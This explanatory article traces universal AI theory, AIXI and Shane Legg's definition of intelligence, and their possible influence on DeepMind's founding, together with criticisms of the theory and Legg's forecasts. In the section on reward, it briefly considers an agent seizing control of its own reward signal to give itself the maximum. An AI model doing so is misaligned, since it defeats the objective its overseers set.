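# Universal intelligence ideas in the founding and mission of DeepMind

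## Background: universal AI theory and DeepMind's founders

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman launched DeepMind, an artificial intelligence company, in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. Its best-known programs are AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. In 2008, Legg completed a doctoral thesis on universal artificial intelligence, the theory of ideal agents that could learn to do well in almost any situation. A few lines of mathematics define such an agent exactly, but no computer can run it.

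It is hard to tell whether this theory shaped one of the world's largest AI laboratories, because Legg was one of three founders and researchers with no interest in the theory held several of the same ideas. Learning from reward, for instance, was already the subject of reinforcement learning, a well-established field, so a DeepMind program that learns from reward is weak evidence of his influence. Better evidence would be something that only the theory supplies, such as Legg's own definition of intelligence in a company document, or an algorithm that its designers derived from the ideal agent. Dates also matter, since nothing Legg wrote before 2010 can have come from the company. Documents from the time deserve more weight than recollections the founders offered after the company had succeeded.

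### Agent, environment and reward

The theory describes an agent and an environment, which is anything the agent interacts with. The agent sends actions to the environment, which returns observations and rewards. Rewards are numbers, and the agent tries to collect as large a total as possible. *Machine Super Intelligence* (Legg, 2008) illustrates this with a game. On each turn, two 50-cent coins are tossed, and the player guesses how many heads will show before they settle. A right guess wins both coins and a wrong guess wins nothing. The player is the agent, the guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the money won is the reward.

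With two fair coins, one head comes up half the time and each of the other results a quarter of the time, so the best policy is to guess one every time. If each coin instead lands heads 80% of the time, two heads come up 64% of the time and one head 32%, so the best guess is two. A player who doesn't know about the bias has to discover it by keeping count. An intelligent agent in the theory faces a larger version of this problem, because it must learn what kind of environment it is in while already acting there.

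Legg thinks that chess, landing an aeroplane and writing a prize-winning novel all fit this frame. Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial which actions bring the most reward over time, uses the same frame, but its researchers usually assume that the latest observation tells the agent everything relevant about the present state. Legg and his supervisor, Marcus Hutter, drop that assumption and let the environment depend on the whole history.

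The goal of getting as much reward as possible also needs a time scale. Legg compares an agent that immediately finds a way to earn 0.5 per turn with one that explores for 90 turns at an average of 0.1 and then earns 1 per turn. After 100 turns the first agent leads 50 to 19, but after 1,000 turns it trails 500 to 919. The theory resolves this with a discount, a schedule that sets how much later rewards count relative to earlier ones.

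### Simplicity and prediction

An agent has to predict in order to choose well. Legg gives the example of the sequence 1, 3, 5, 7. Most people say 9 comes next, because these are the odd numbers. But a longer formula gives the same four numbers followed by 33, and the data do not rule it out. Epicurus held that one should keep every explanation that fits the facts, while William of Ockham's razor favours the simplest. Universal AI theory combines these two old principles and defines "simple" exactly.

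The exact version is Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object. A program that prints 1s forever takes one short line of code, while Legg estimates that a program for the digits of π would be at least ten times as long. The length depends on the reference machine, in effect the programming language. Changing the language shifts every length by at most a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of a translator between the two languages. This constant hardly matters for long data but can outweigh everything else for short data.

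In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff turned this idea into a method of prediction, now known as Solomonoff induction. It takes every program whose output agrees with the data so far and gives shorter programs more weight, halving the weight with each extra bit. A 3-bit program has weight 1/8 and a 10-bit program 1/1024, the chance of producing each by tossing a fair coin for every bit. Suppose that a 3-bit program prints the odd numbers, a 10-bit program prints the sequence leading to 33, and no other program fits. The weights are in the ratio 128 to 1, so the method gives 9 a probability of 128/129, a little over 99%. If the next number is 33 instead, the method discards the short program and bases its predictions on the long one.

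Solomonoff also proved that the method learns fast. For any source of binary data that a program can describe, the expected squared errors of the method's predictions, added up over an endless sequence, stay below about 0.35 times the length of that description in bits. For a source with a 100-bit description, the total is at most about 35. Legg writes that one might regard the philosophical problem of induction as solved, except that nobody can compute the method.

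### AIXI

In the late 1990s Hutter extended Solomonoff's predictor, which only observes, to an agent that also acts, and called it AIXI. AIXI replaces the unknown true environment with a mixture of all computable environments, each weighted by its simplicity and by how well it accounts for what the agent has seen. For each action now available, it then considers every possible course of later actions, observations and rewards. It chooses the action with the highest expected total discounted reward. In the coin game, AIXI would start with every computable theory of the coins, and the tosses would shift weight to the theories that predicted them.

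Nobody can run this, for two reasons. First, the weights depend on the lengths of the shortest programs that produce the data, and no general procedure can find these lengths. A short program that has been running for a year may still print the right data or may run forever, and Alan Turing's result on the halting problem shows that no general test can tell which. Compression software gives only an upper limit on the shortest length. Second, the planning step searches through all possible futures, and like the weighting step, it assumes unlimited computing power.

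Legg explains that AIXI has limits even with unlimited computing power. Hutter proved that if any agent can learn to approach the best possible performance throughout a class of environments, the version of AIXI built for that class does too. But in some environments, no agent can reliably learn to do well. Legg uses Hutter's example of two unmarked doors, one leading to endless reward and the other to none, with no way back. An agent that doesn't already know which door is which can only guess.

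Learning can also be slow. If only one of 1,024 buttons gives a reward, ten bits are enough to identify it, but an agent that has to find it by trial and error will press about 500 wrong ones on average. Each extra bit doubles the number of mistakes, whereas in pure prediction the total error grows in proportion to the complexity of the source. Legg calls the lack of good results on learning speed a significant weakness of the theory. He also reports that attempts to scale the ideas down had not yet produced a practical algorithm that mainstream researchers adopted.

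### The universal AI outlook

The mathematics of universal AI could hardly be used unchanged in a company's products, but the outlook Legg brought to DeepMind could carry over. That outlook consists of four claims.

Legg defined intelligence as a general ability to achieve goals. He reached this definition by collecting dozens of others from psychologists and AI researchers and identifying what they had in common. He then expressed it as a formula for scoring an agent by its expected reward across all computable environments. His definition doesn't include language, consciousness or likeness to humans.

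The outlook also includes the idea that a single agent could learn any task from reward. AIXI supports this idea, but only for tasks that an agent with no prior knowledge could learn. If one of two doors leads to lasting reward and the other to lasting punishment, with no way back, such an agent can't learn which to choose without risking a permanent mistake.

Another claim is that good prediction is the core of this ability. AIXI combines a universal predictor with a planner, and only the predictor learns. Legg guessed in 2008 that a breakthrough was more likely to come from finding an efficient way to predict many kinds of sequences than from simplifying the ideal agent. The example of the 1,024 buttons limits this claim, because the hard part there is getting the data.

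The last claim is that machines far above human level are possible and dangerous. Legg argues for this more from physics than from AIXI. A human brain weighs about 1.4 kg and uses 25 watts, while a large supercomputer in 2008 could draw 10 megawatts. Nerve fibres carry signals at up to 75 metres per second, and a wire on a chip carries them about 4 million times faster. Legg concludes that if the brain is a machine, it is not the most intelligent one that could exist. He adds that a machine far above human level would be an enormous source of power, and that people should study the risks well before one seems close. This argument does not depend on Solomonoff's work, so of the four claims it is the weakest evidence of the theory's influence.

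### The founders up to 2009

Legg is a New Zealander who began programming at the age of nine and graduated from the University of Waikato in 1996, according to Stuff's *Google DeepMind founder and leader in artificial intelligence returns to Hamilton*. He trained in mathematics and then worked as a software engineer, mostly for American AI companies. One of his employers was the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that Legg proposed "Artificial General Intelligence" as a book title when Goertzel thought "Real AI" was too controversial. Goertzel learned some years later that another researcher, Mark Gubrud, had already used the phrase.

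In 2003 Legg returned to university for a doctorate under Hutter at IDSIA, an AI institute near Lugano in Switzerland. His thesis won a prize of 10,000 Canadian dollars from the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, an organisation concerned with the safety of advanced AI, whose work he had praised in the last chapter. He then moved to the Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit at University College London, where he met Hassabis.

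By then Legg was looking to the brain as well as to universal AI. Upcoming (2009), an events site, announced a talk of his that October that ranged from Solomonoff induction and AIXI to whether the brain can teach AI builders anything useful, which he thought it could. In March 2010 he gave a whole seminar on the subject, the Oxford Martin School's *What can the architecture of the brain teach us about artificial intelligence?* (2010). This makes the theory's influence harder to isolate, because DeepMind's interest in the brain could have come from Legg as well as from Hassabis.

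Hassabis reached master standard at chess at 13, according to the Francis Crick Institute's *Crick lecture Demis Hassabis*. He joined the games company Bullfrog at 16 and programmed the simulation game *Theme Park* at 17. After a computer science degree at Cambridge, he founded his own games studio, Elixir, in 1998, according to the Academy of Achievement's *All achievers*. He then took a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience at University College London, and the journal *Science* counted his research on memory and imagination among the ten breakthroughs of 2007, according to the Royal Society's *Sir Demis Hassabis CBE FREng FRS*.

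Suleyman's background was outside mathematics and computing. He left Oxford at 19 to help set up a telephone counselling service, which grew into one of the largest mental health support services of its kind in Britain, according to the Berggruen Institute's *Mustafa Suleyman*. He then worked as a policy officer for Ken Livingstone, the Mayor of London, and helped start a consultancy, Reos Partners. Neither his career nor Hassabis's involved universal AI theory, so if the theory reached DeepMind, it was probably through Legg.

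### The thesis

Legg defended *Machine Super Intelligence* at the University of Lugano on 17 June 2008. His committee was Hutter (adviser), Jürgen Schmidhuber of IDSIA and the Technical University of Munich (co-adviser), Fernando Pedone and Matthias Hauswirth of the University of Lugano, and Marco Wiering of Utrecht University, according to the notice of the defence (Università della Svizzera italiana, *Machine Super Intelligence*, 2008).

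In chapter 1 Legg surveys definitions and tests of intelligence in humans, animals and machines. Chapter 2 introduces AIXI to readers who find Hutter's own accounts too technical. In chapter 3 Legg sorts environments into classes and identifies those in which a universal agent learns to behave optimally, and in chapter 4 he builds his measure of machine intelligence. In chapter 5 he proves that an algorithm able to predict very complex sequences must itself be complex, and that beyond a certain point Gödel's incompleteness theorem prevents anyone from proving which algorithms have this power. In chapter 6 he presents a reinforcement learning rule, derived from Hutter's handwritten notes, that sets its own learning rate. Legg tested it on small problems, including a grid of 70 squares with a "wind" that pushes the agent off course, where it earned more reward than the standard method but needed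 more computation per step. In chapter 7 he considers three routes to intelligent machines (scaling down the theory, simulating the brain and artificial evolution) and asks whether building them is wise.

### Main dates

- 2008: Legg defends his thesis in Lugano.
- 2009: Legg moves to the Gatsby Unit in London.
- 2010: Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman launch DeepMind.
- 2014: Google buys the company, for 650 million dollars by the Berggruen Institute's figure.
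- 2015: AlphaGo beats a professional Go player, the first program to do so.
- 2016: AlphaGo wins four games out of five against the champion Lee Sedol.
- 2020: Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper present AlphaFold2, which has since helped them to predict the structure of virtually all known proteins, according to Nobel Prize Outreach's *Demis Hassabis* (2024).
- 2021: DeepMind opens a public database of AlphaFold's predictions.
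- 2024: Hassabis receives a quarter of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for protein structure prediction.

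## Legg's definition of intelligence as average performance over all environments

Legg begins his thesis by asking what intelligence is, a question he thought most AI researchers avoided. He complains that books on AI usually mention the Turing test, remark that intelligence is poorly defined, and move on to algorithms. A machine passes the Turing test if human judges who exchange typed messages with it can't tell it from a person. Legg thinks this tests how humanlike a machine is, since it has to fake typing errors and slow arithmetic to pass. The result also depends on the judges. In one contest they took a human for a machine, and one judge explained that no human would know that much about Shakespeare.

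IQ tests don't suit machines. An IQ score places a person relative to a population, but the population of machines keeps changing and might span many orders of magnitude in ability. A programmer could also write a separate routine for each common type of IQ question, and the resulting program might score respectably while being nearly useless at anything else. Legg wanted an absolute scale that would work for a dog, a person, a chess computer or a machine with senses unlike any animal's.

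### The informal definition

Legg believed that the collection of definitions of intelligence he worked from was the largest in existence. Alfred Binet, who developed the first modern intelligence test in 1905, and his colleague Simon described intelligence as a faculty of adapting oneself to circumstances. In 1937, Bingham described it as an organism's ability to solve new problems. The psychologist Robert Sternberg described it as skill in achieving whatever one wants in life, which for some people means good grades and for others success at basketball.

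In practically all of these definitions, an individual deals with something outside itself, such as an environment or a problem. Many also mention success, which implies a goal, though they don't specify which goal. They also stress learning and adapting, which would be pointless if the individual already knew everything about its situation. Legg condensed these features into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

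Legg's definition deliberately leaves out specific mental abilities. Fifty-two experts had signed a statement that describes intelligence as a capability for reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly and learning quickly, among other things. Legg regards these abilities as means of achieving goals. A person who lacked any of them would achieve fewer goals, so the definition already covers them, and a machine might reach its goals through abilities that humans don't have. He treats knowledge the same way, since a library holds a lot of it but can't use it.

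Several researchers had wanted to include efficiency in the definition of intelligence. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, for example, defined intelligence as the ability to use limited resources, including time, optimally to achieve goals. Legg considers this addition either unnecessary or wrong. If every real machine has limited resources, the definition doesn't need to mention them. If someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to call the resulting machines unintelligent because they used so much computation. He adds that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, we wouldn't consider it more intelligent than the human just because its brain is smaller. How fast an agent learns from experience does affect its score under Legg's definition, because a slow learner achieves less in the meantime.

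Other researchers had used wording similar to Legg's. Legg quotes Fogel, who in 1995 wrote of adaptive behaviour that meets goals in a range of environments, and John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, who wrote of an ability to achieve goals in the world. If a DeepMind document only links intelligence to goals, the idea could have come from any of them.

### The formula

The informal definition doesn't settle how wide the range of environments should be, or how to combine an agent's results in different ones. Legg settles both with a formula in the fourth chapter of his thesis. He had already published it with his supervisor, Marcus Hutter, and *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) traces it to Hutter's earlier work on AIXI. Hutter had defined an ordering of agents from better to worse, with AIXI at the top, while the new formula gives each agent a number.

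Legg and Hutter published a short description of the measure in 2005, two years before the paper with the long survey of definitions, so the survey probably did more to justify the formula than to produce it. This fits with Legg's explanation in his thesis that a performance measure designed so that AIXI scores highest can't be called "intelligence" until someone shows how it relates to what people mean by the word.

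The formula is:

score(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, a number between 0 and 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it, so the weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with each extra bit. The score adds up the agent's expected reward in each environment, multiplied by that environment's weight. The weights total no more than 1, so the score also lies between 0 and 1. Legg calls this score the agent's universal intelligence and writes it as Υ (upsilon).

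Legg needed a way to give the agent a goal. Building the goal into the agent would limit each agent to one goal, and explaining it in words would rule out anything without language, including dogs and cats. People who test animals avoid this problem by rewarding the behaviour they want with food, and Legg does the same with a numerical signal. The environment sets the goal by determining when the agent is rewarded. Legg concedes that, as in research on animals, the tester can't easily tell whether an agent failed to solve the task or failed to work out what the task was.

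The definition also needed a way to weigh early rewards against later ones. AIXI uses a discount, but including one in the definition of intelligence would make it depend on an arbitrary number. Legg and Hutter give the example of a discount of 0.95 per step. A reward of 0.7 is then worth about 0.42 if it comes ten steps later and about 0.004 after a hundred, so the agent won't plan more than about 20 steps ahead. Looking five steps ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess, and for any fixed horizon there is some task that needs a longer one. Legg and Hutter therefore drop the discount and include only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. Some of these give their reward early and others late, so together they cover every possible preference about time.

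Legg includes every environment whose probabilities a program can calculate. These environments can involve chance, because a short program can state the odds of a series of coin tosses even though no program can predict the results. A wider class would include environments that no computer could simulate, and most of them would have no pattern for an agent to learn. Some critics objected that the real universe might not be computable. Legg replies that no known law of physics, including quantum theory, is incomputable in this sense. If physicists did find such a law, computable models would still describe the universe accurately in a huge range of situations, and an agent that coped with the models would most likely cope with the universe.

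There are infinitely many such environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg chooses the weights by Ockham's razor, on the grounds that people generally consider it intelligent to prefer simple explanations. He notes that IQ tests reward this too, since the correct answer to a number-sequence question is the simplest continuation. The rule that an environment's weight halves with each extra bit in its shortest description comes from Solomonoff induction.

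An agent that reasons well in this way can still do badly in a particular environment. Legg imagines a man who lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each and asks "Yes or No?" A player who answers yes gets the note, and a player who answers no loses it. By the thirteenth note, any sensible player is saying yes every time, but the man will shoot anyone who says yes to that note. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive. Legg wants a measure that rewards good reasoning on average, even if it sometimes leads to disaster, which is one reason he adds up results over many environments.

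Legg also distinguishes an environment's complexity from its difficulty. An environment with very intricate rules is complex but easy if it gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. He weights environments by their complexity because Ockham's razor is about which explanation is likely to be true, not how hard it is to earn a reward. He allows that weighting each environment by the complexity of its simplest good solution may have some merit.

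### How the measure ranks agents

No one can calculate these scores exactly, so Legg ranks agents by reasoning about how they would perform. An agent that acts at random scores low because it misses even the simplest patterns, though some environments give high rewards whatever it does. Only an agent that was trying to fail would do worse. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, point out that failing thoroughly is just as hard as succeeding, because reversing the rewards would turn the worst possible agent into the best.

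Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, also scores low. It excels at chess, but chess is complex enough to carry only a small weight, and Deep Blue fails in nearly every other environment. Legg contrasts it with the champion Garry Kasparov, who would still be a formidable player if the rules changed. By Legg's formula, a trivial program that can learn to predict only an endless row of 0s or an endless row of 1s outscores Deep Blue, because very short programs can generate those two rows. Legg admits that intuition suggests the reverse. He answers that such cases arise only with artificial specialists, since any person who can play chess can also continue a row of 0s.

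Early AI researchers worked on general systems for simple reasoning and pattern matching, found them hard to extend, and turned to programs that solved one specific problem. Legg writes that, by the universal measure, the field had gone backwards. Anyone who accepted the measure would have reason to prefer a system that is mediocre at many tasks to one that excels at a single game. AlphaGo, which plays only Go, would presumably score about as badly as Deep Blue.

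Legg describes a very basic general learner that keeps a table of what it observed, what it did and what reward followed. Nine times out of ten it takes the action with the best record, and otherwise it acts at random. Almost every environment has some regularity that this agent can exploit, so it scores higher than both the random agent and Deep Blue. But it misses patterns that depend on its own past behaviour. In one environment, the agent can go up or down and gets a reward whenever it does the opposite of what it did last time. The basic learner can't connect its present action with its previous one, but a learner whose table covers the last two steps can, so that learner scores higher.

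Planning also raises an agent's score. In another of Legg's environments, the agent starts at the bottom of a playground slide. Resting there gives a reward of 1/32 on the first turn and 1/64 on the second. Climbing gives no reward, but sliding down on the next turn gives 1/4. An agent that maximizes only its next reward stays at the bottom and gets 3/64 over the two turns, while one that maximizes the sum of its next two rewards climbs and gets more than five times as much. Legg argues that the measure ranks these agents as most people would, with a higher score for each increase in memory or foresight. He says it is usually difficult to see which of several more complicated agents would score higher.

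AIXI scores highest on Legg's measure, once he removes its discount and limits it to environments whose total reward can't exceed 1. This follows from the definitions, because AIXI maximises exactly the quantity that the measure uses to score agents, with the same weights. No future machine can therefore score higher than AIXI, however powerful its hardware.

### A worked example

The real formula adds up infinitely many terms, but three imaginary environments can illustrate how it works. If their shortest programs are 2, 4 and 10 bits long, their weights are 1/4, 1/16 and 1/1,024. A specialist that collects the full reward of 1 in the 10-bit environment and nothing in the others scores 1/1,024, or about 0.001. A generalist that collects 0.5 in all three scores half the sum of the weights, or about 0.157, which is roughly 160 times the specialist's score.

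These lengths depend on the reference machine, which is the programming language used to write the programs. In another language, the 10-bit environment might take 2 bits and the 2-bit environment 10. The specialist's environment would then have a weight of 1/4, even though both agents behave exactly as before in every environment.

| Agent | Reward in the three environments | Score in the first language | Score in the second language |
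|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 0, 0, 1 | 0.001 | 0.25 |
| Generalist | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.157 | 0.157 |

The specialist now has the higher score. It originally scored low because its environment was complicated to describe, which was true only in the first language.

### Dependence on the reference machine

Legg knew of this problem. A change of language shifts every program length by at most a fixed number of bits, so it multiplies or divides a weight by at most a fixed factor. He says this gives some protection, but it is not much, because the factor doubles with each extra bit. The swap in the example shifted lengths by 8 bits, which changes a weight by a factor of 256. If the translator between two languages is 100 bits long, the factor can be as large as 2 to the power of 100, about 1 followed by 30 zeros.

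Legg responded by restricting the choice to simple reference machines. He expected switching between simple machines to make little difference to the scores of highly intelligent agents, and he thought his ranking of simple agents was not very sensitive to the choice either. He also passed on the neuroscientist Peter Dayan's suggestion to let the agent keep its memory from one test environment to the next, so that an intelligent agent could adapt to the test's language. Legg offered no proofs for these expectations and acknowledged that nobody had found an elegant solution.

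The most serious criticism came from inside the theory. Hutter, who invented AIXI, and Leike proved that the choice of reference machine can reverse the ranking of agents. One of their constructions uses an environment that gives zero reward forever if the agent's first action is the one AIXI takes, and the maximum reward forever after any other first action. A reference machine can give this environment 99.9% of the total weight and share the remaining 0.1% among all environments in the usual way. This is a legitimate choice because every environment still has some weight. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, and any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999.

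This construction rigs the scoring and leaves the agent unchanged. Leike and Hutter also do the reverse by building AIXI with a bad reference machine and scoring it with an ordinary one. They pick any rule of behaviour that a program can follow, however foolish, and give half the weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the rule but gives no more reward once the agent breaks it. AIXI starts out expecting that breaking the rule will probably end its rewards, so it obeys unless the reward it expects from obeying is already very low. While it obeys, it sees exactly what it would see in an environment without the penalty, so it never learns that the penalty isn't real. AIXI can therefore score close to the lowest possible. By choosing a reference machine for scoring that suits the agent, they can also give almost any agent a very high score, including one that does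 nothing.

Legg's preference for simple machines doesn't obviously exclude these cases. Leike and Hutter calculate how long a translator between the ordinary machine and the bad one must be. To make AIXI obey whenever it expects to collect more than a thousandth of the maximum reward, the bad machine needs at most ten extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs. The translator in the other direction is longer when the rule is complicated, but "do nothing" is a very short rule. Leike and Hutter call these machines unnatural, and their results show only that bad choices exist, so one could still hope for a definition of "natural" that rules them out. In the most notable attempt, Müller looked for machines that other universal machines simulate easily, but the calculation turned out to have no solution. One could also require short translators to and from some standard machine, but then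 one has to choose the standard.

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) defends Solomonoff's method of prediction on the grounds that different reference machines come to give the same predictions as a sequence gets longer. This is a good defence for prediction, where the data arrive whatever the predictor does, but it doesn't carry over to agents. An agent that never tries an action gets no data about it, so a bad starting assumption can last forever. The total reward is also limited, so an agent that corrects a bad assumption late may have little left to earn.

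Extra exploration can help an agent overcome a bad choice of weights. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), such a choice can keep AIXI from ever becoming optimal, and one remedy is Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and acts for a while as if it were true. Leike and Hutter discuss a similar remedy and warn that the agent would take actions it knows are very likely to be extremely costly or dangerous. These remedies change the agent but don't settle which reference machine should set the weights in Legg's score.

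Leike and Hutter prove that no agent does at least as well as another in every environment and better in some. For each agent, they construct an environment that rewards exactly what that agent does and punishes a rival as soon as it acts differently. An agent with such an advantage would have scored higher on any reference machine, which would have made part of the ranking independent of the choice of machine. Without one, even Legg's ranking of the simple learners depends on the weights. The objection still stands, and it is the most damaging one, because Legg had promised a scale free of cultural bias and the choice of reference machine introduces its own bias.

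### No free lunch and Ockham's razor

Edmonds argued in 2006 that a universal definition of intelligence is impossible because of the "no free lunch" theorem, which Wolpert and Macready published in 1997. The theorem's basic idea is that no method beats any other on average if every possible problem counts equally. Suppose an agent has seen 0, 0, 0 and has to predict the next digit. The sequence could continue with 0 or 1. If the two possibilities count equally, both guesses are equally good, and the same is true at every later step.

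Legg replies that his measure gives more weight to environments with shorter programs. An endless row of 0s has a shorter program than most other sequences that begin with three 0s, so it has more weight, and an agent that predicts 0 earns a higher score. This answers Edmonds's objection because the theorem doesn't apply when the weights are unequal. Legg adds that a more general theorem might still limit every agent that a computer can run, though he knew of none.

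But Legg's reply makes the score depend entirely on the weights, and here too the reference machine causes trouble. Leike and Hutter construct a machine for agents with a fixed lifetime. For each step of the agent's life, it reads a random bit that determines whether to swap the agent's two possible actions. An agent that chooses left is equally likely to get left or right, so no choice is better than another and every agent has the same score. This is the kind of free-lunch problem Edmonds had in mind, and it arises even though the weighting meets all the formal requirements. Leike and Hutter consider the machine unnatural because its shortest program is longer than the agent's life. Legg's measure also doesn't set a fixed lifetime. So his reply still holds, but only for a sensible choice of machine.

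Other critics reject the preference for simplicity itself. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to tie intelligence to decisions in a wide range of environments, but doesn't accept Ockham's razor as a reason for the weights. Legg defends the razor on the grounds that people generally think it rational and that following it earns higher scores on IQ tests. This support is fairly weak, because people write IQ tests for other people, and the simple patterns in them may reflect the questions psychologists like to set more than they reflect all computable environments. The argument is also somewhat circular, since an agent that bets on simplicity is bound to do well if simple environments have most of the weight. Someone who doubts the razor therefore has no reason to be impressed by an agent's score.

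### Uncomputability

The measure is uncomputable because it depends on Kolmogorov complexity, which is uncomputable. Legg accepts this and argues that a definition and a test serve different purposes. He compares his definition with the mathematical definition of a random sequence as one with no significant regularity. Nobody can check a sequence for every possible regularity, so statisticians use a battery of tests. If passing those tests were the definition of randomness, someone could construct a sequence that followed a regular pattern but still counted as random. Legg thinks it better to define the ideal precisely and then look for better tests of it.

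Legg also sketches how a test might work. It could generate programs at random, run the agent in the environments they describe, and weight the results by program length. To avoid the uncomputable part of his definition, it could use a measure of complexity that also counts a program's running time. Hernández-Orallo's C-Test had already done this for sequence questions, such as which letter follows a, d, g, j (the answer is m). People's scores on the C-Test correlate with their IQ scores. Legg's main criticism is that the questions don't require any interaction, so a very good predictor could excel at them and still be unable to act. After DeepMind's launch, Legg and Veness worked on building a practical test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011).

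No program can reach the highest possible score, because AIXI is uncomputable, but Leike and Hutter prove that programs can get arbitrarily close to that score. Their proof uses a table that stores what AIXI would do in every situation during its first steps, up to the point where later rewards hardly matter. The table is finite, so a simple program can read from it. The proof shows that such a table exists but gives no way to fill it in, which would require working out AIXI's choices.

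The philosopher Ned Block had used a similar table against the Turing test. He imagined a machine that passes by looking up every answer in a gigantic list, and argued that such a machine has no real intelligence. Legg, by contrast, counts any agent that succeeds in a huge range of environments as intelligent, whether it uses a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table. Uncomputability is thus no objection to the measure as a definition, but it is a serious obstacle to measuring a real machine, since any practical test has to rely on a finite sample and a substitute for the complexity term.

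### The restriction to reward

Reward comes from outside the agent in Legg's framework, and some critics think an agent that can't choose its own goals is only a powerful optimiser. Legg doubts that humans are so different. People choose to become scientists, teachers or rock stars, but he suggests that deeper biological drives, for status or for the care of children, may lie behind those choices. He acknowledges that the evolutionary psychology he draws on is controversial. He thinks external reward is probably a good idea for machines anyway, because we want to set their main objective ourselves.

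Another objection is that Legg's definition has the environment supply the reward, whereas the pain of touching something hot arises inside the person. Legg admits that a more accurate framework would have a separate goal system that interprets the state of the world and rewards the agent accordingly, but he includes this system in the environment for simplicity. He won't put it in the agent, because an agent that controlled its own reward could just give itself the maximum forever. This reply is enough for a definition, since the mathematics works wherever one draws the line between agent and environment. In a real machine, though, the reward signal has to be somewhere, and Legg's formula doesn't account for the possibility that the agent might gain control of it.

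Critics also object that an intelligent agent may earn no reward. A person who sits in a dark room thinking hard about a problem achieves nothing in the environment at that moment, and a bored child may rush through an IQ test to go outside and play. Legg answers that calling someone intelligent means that their intelligence would show in some reasonable set-up. A blind person may need an oral test, and the child a bribe. If no set-up could reveal the supposed intelligence, he considers it meaningless. This answer is reasonable, but it adds something to the formula, which scores an agent only on the reward it actually collects. To compare two agents fairly, a tester still has to decide how to connect each one to the test and how to motivate it to seek the reward.

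### How humans understand intelligence

Many people object that intelligence is a human concept, and that a formula covering every conceivable machine must be about something else. Legg compares them with the astronomer Simon Newcomb, who was sceptical of heavier-than-air flight. Newcomb eventually accepted that aeroplanes moved through the air at great speed, but denied that this was flying, because birds did something quite different. Everyone else extended the word to aeroplanes, and Legg expects the word "intelligence" to be extended to machines in the same way. He also points out that someone who feels "full of energy" on a spring day doesn't mean quite what a physicist means by energy, and nobody thinks physics should change its definition.

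Legg takes a similar line on understanding, creativity, emotion and consciousness. John Searle had argued that a system could appear intelligent without understanding anything, for instance by following rules for handling Chinese characters. Legg replies that understanding matters to him only if it makes a measurable difference to performance. Any such difference is already reflected in the score, which covers performance in every well-defined situation. Understanding that makes no difference has no bearing on his aim of building powerful and flexible machines. This won't persuade anyone who cares about what goes on inside a mind, and Legg hardly tries to. He says that if they want to reserve the word "intelligence" for humans, he is interested in something more general.

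That is a fair defence of the research aim, but nobody knows where a person would come on the scale. Legg writes that humans should do well in simple environments, but that much of the brain is specialised for information from the human senses, and that a person might not score very high compared with some learning algorithms. An AI laboratory therefore can't use the measure to determine when a machine has reached human level. Legg later based his definition of minimal AGI on the cognitive tasks that most people can typically do.

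## Legg's early estimates of when human-level AI would come and how dangerous it would be

Universal AI theory does not indicate when a machine will reach human level. In his thesis, Legg wrote that it was impossible to foresee when a breakthrough in efficient prediction would come, and that there was little anyone could do to estimate how likely one was. By his own later account, however, he had been predicting since 1999 that roughly human-level AI would arrive in 2025.

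Legg's published reasons for this date came from computer hardware and neuroscience, so the forecast is weak evidence that universal AI theory shaped DeepMind. But he expected human-level AI within about 15 years, which helps explain why someone who held the theory might start a company in 2010 rather than leave the subject to academics.

### The computing argument

Legg begins his argument in the thesis by estimating the brain's computing power. The human cortex, the brain's outer layer, has about 10^10 neurons and 10^14 synapses, the connections between them. Neurons fire around 100 times a second. If each synapse performs one operation per firing, the cortex performs about 10^16 operations a second. The fastest computer at the time, IBM's Roadrunner, performed about 10^15, and engineers were designing machines ten times as fast.

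Legg called this estimate crude. Molecular neuroscientists tended to think the brain does far more computation, some theoretical neuroscientists thought it might do less, and nobody would know until a simulation produced intelligence. But he pointed out that if the estimate was 100 times too low, the wait for a fast enough computer would be only about ten years. If hardware keeps improving at that pace, with speeds doubling roughly every 18 months, each further factor of ten adds another five years, so even a large error about the brain moves the date only moderately.

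In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (Legg, 2009), a blog post reviewing his predictions, Legg extended his plot of the speeds of the fastest computers over the previous 50 years. He expected about 10^18 operations a second by 2020 and 10^20 before 2030. People had told him in 1990 and again in 2000 that such growth couldn't last another decade, and they had been wrong both times. He concluded that computing power was unlikely to be the obstacle any more, and that the main question was whether anyone could find the right algorithms.

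Legg had spent the year studying the brain at the Gatsby Unit, and he thought its overall layout resembled a sensible design for a general AI, with a reinforcement learning system underneath and layers above it that build up abstractions for perception and action. Leading experts told him they already had a good idea of how the reinforcement learning part worked and would understand it within ten years. The cortex was the hard part, and he doubted that neuroscientists would learn enough about it within five years to help AI builders. He guessed that machine learning researchers would instead fill the gap within ten years, with models such as deep belief networks, an early kind of many-layered neural network.

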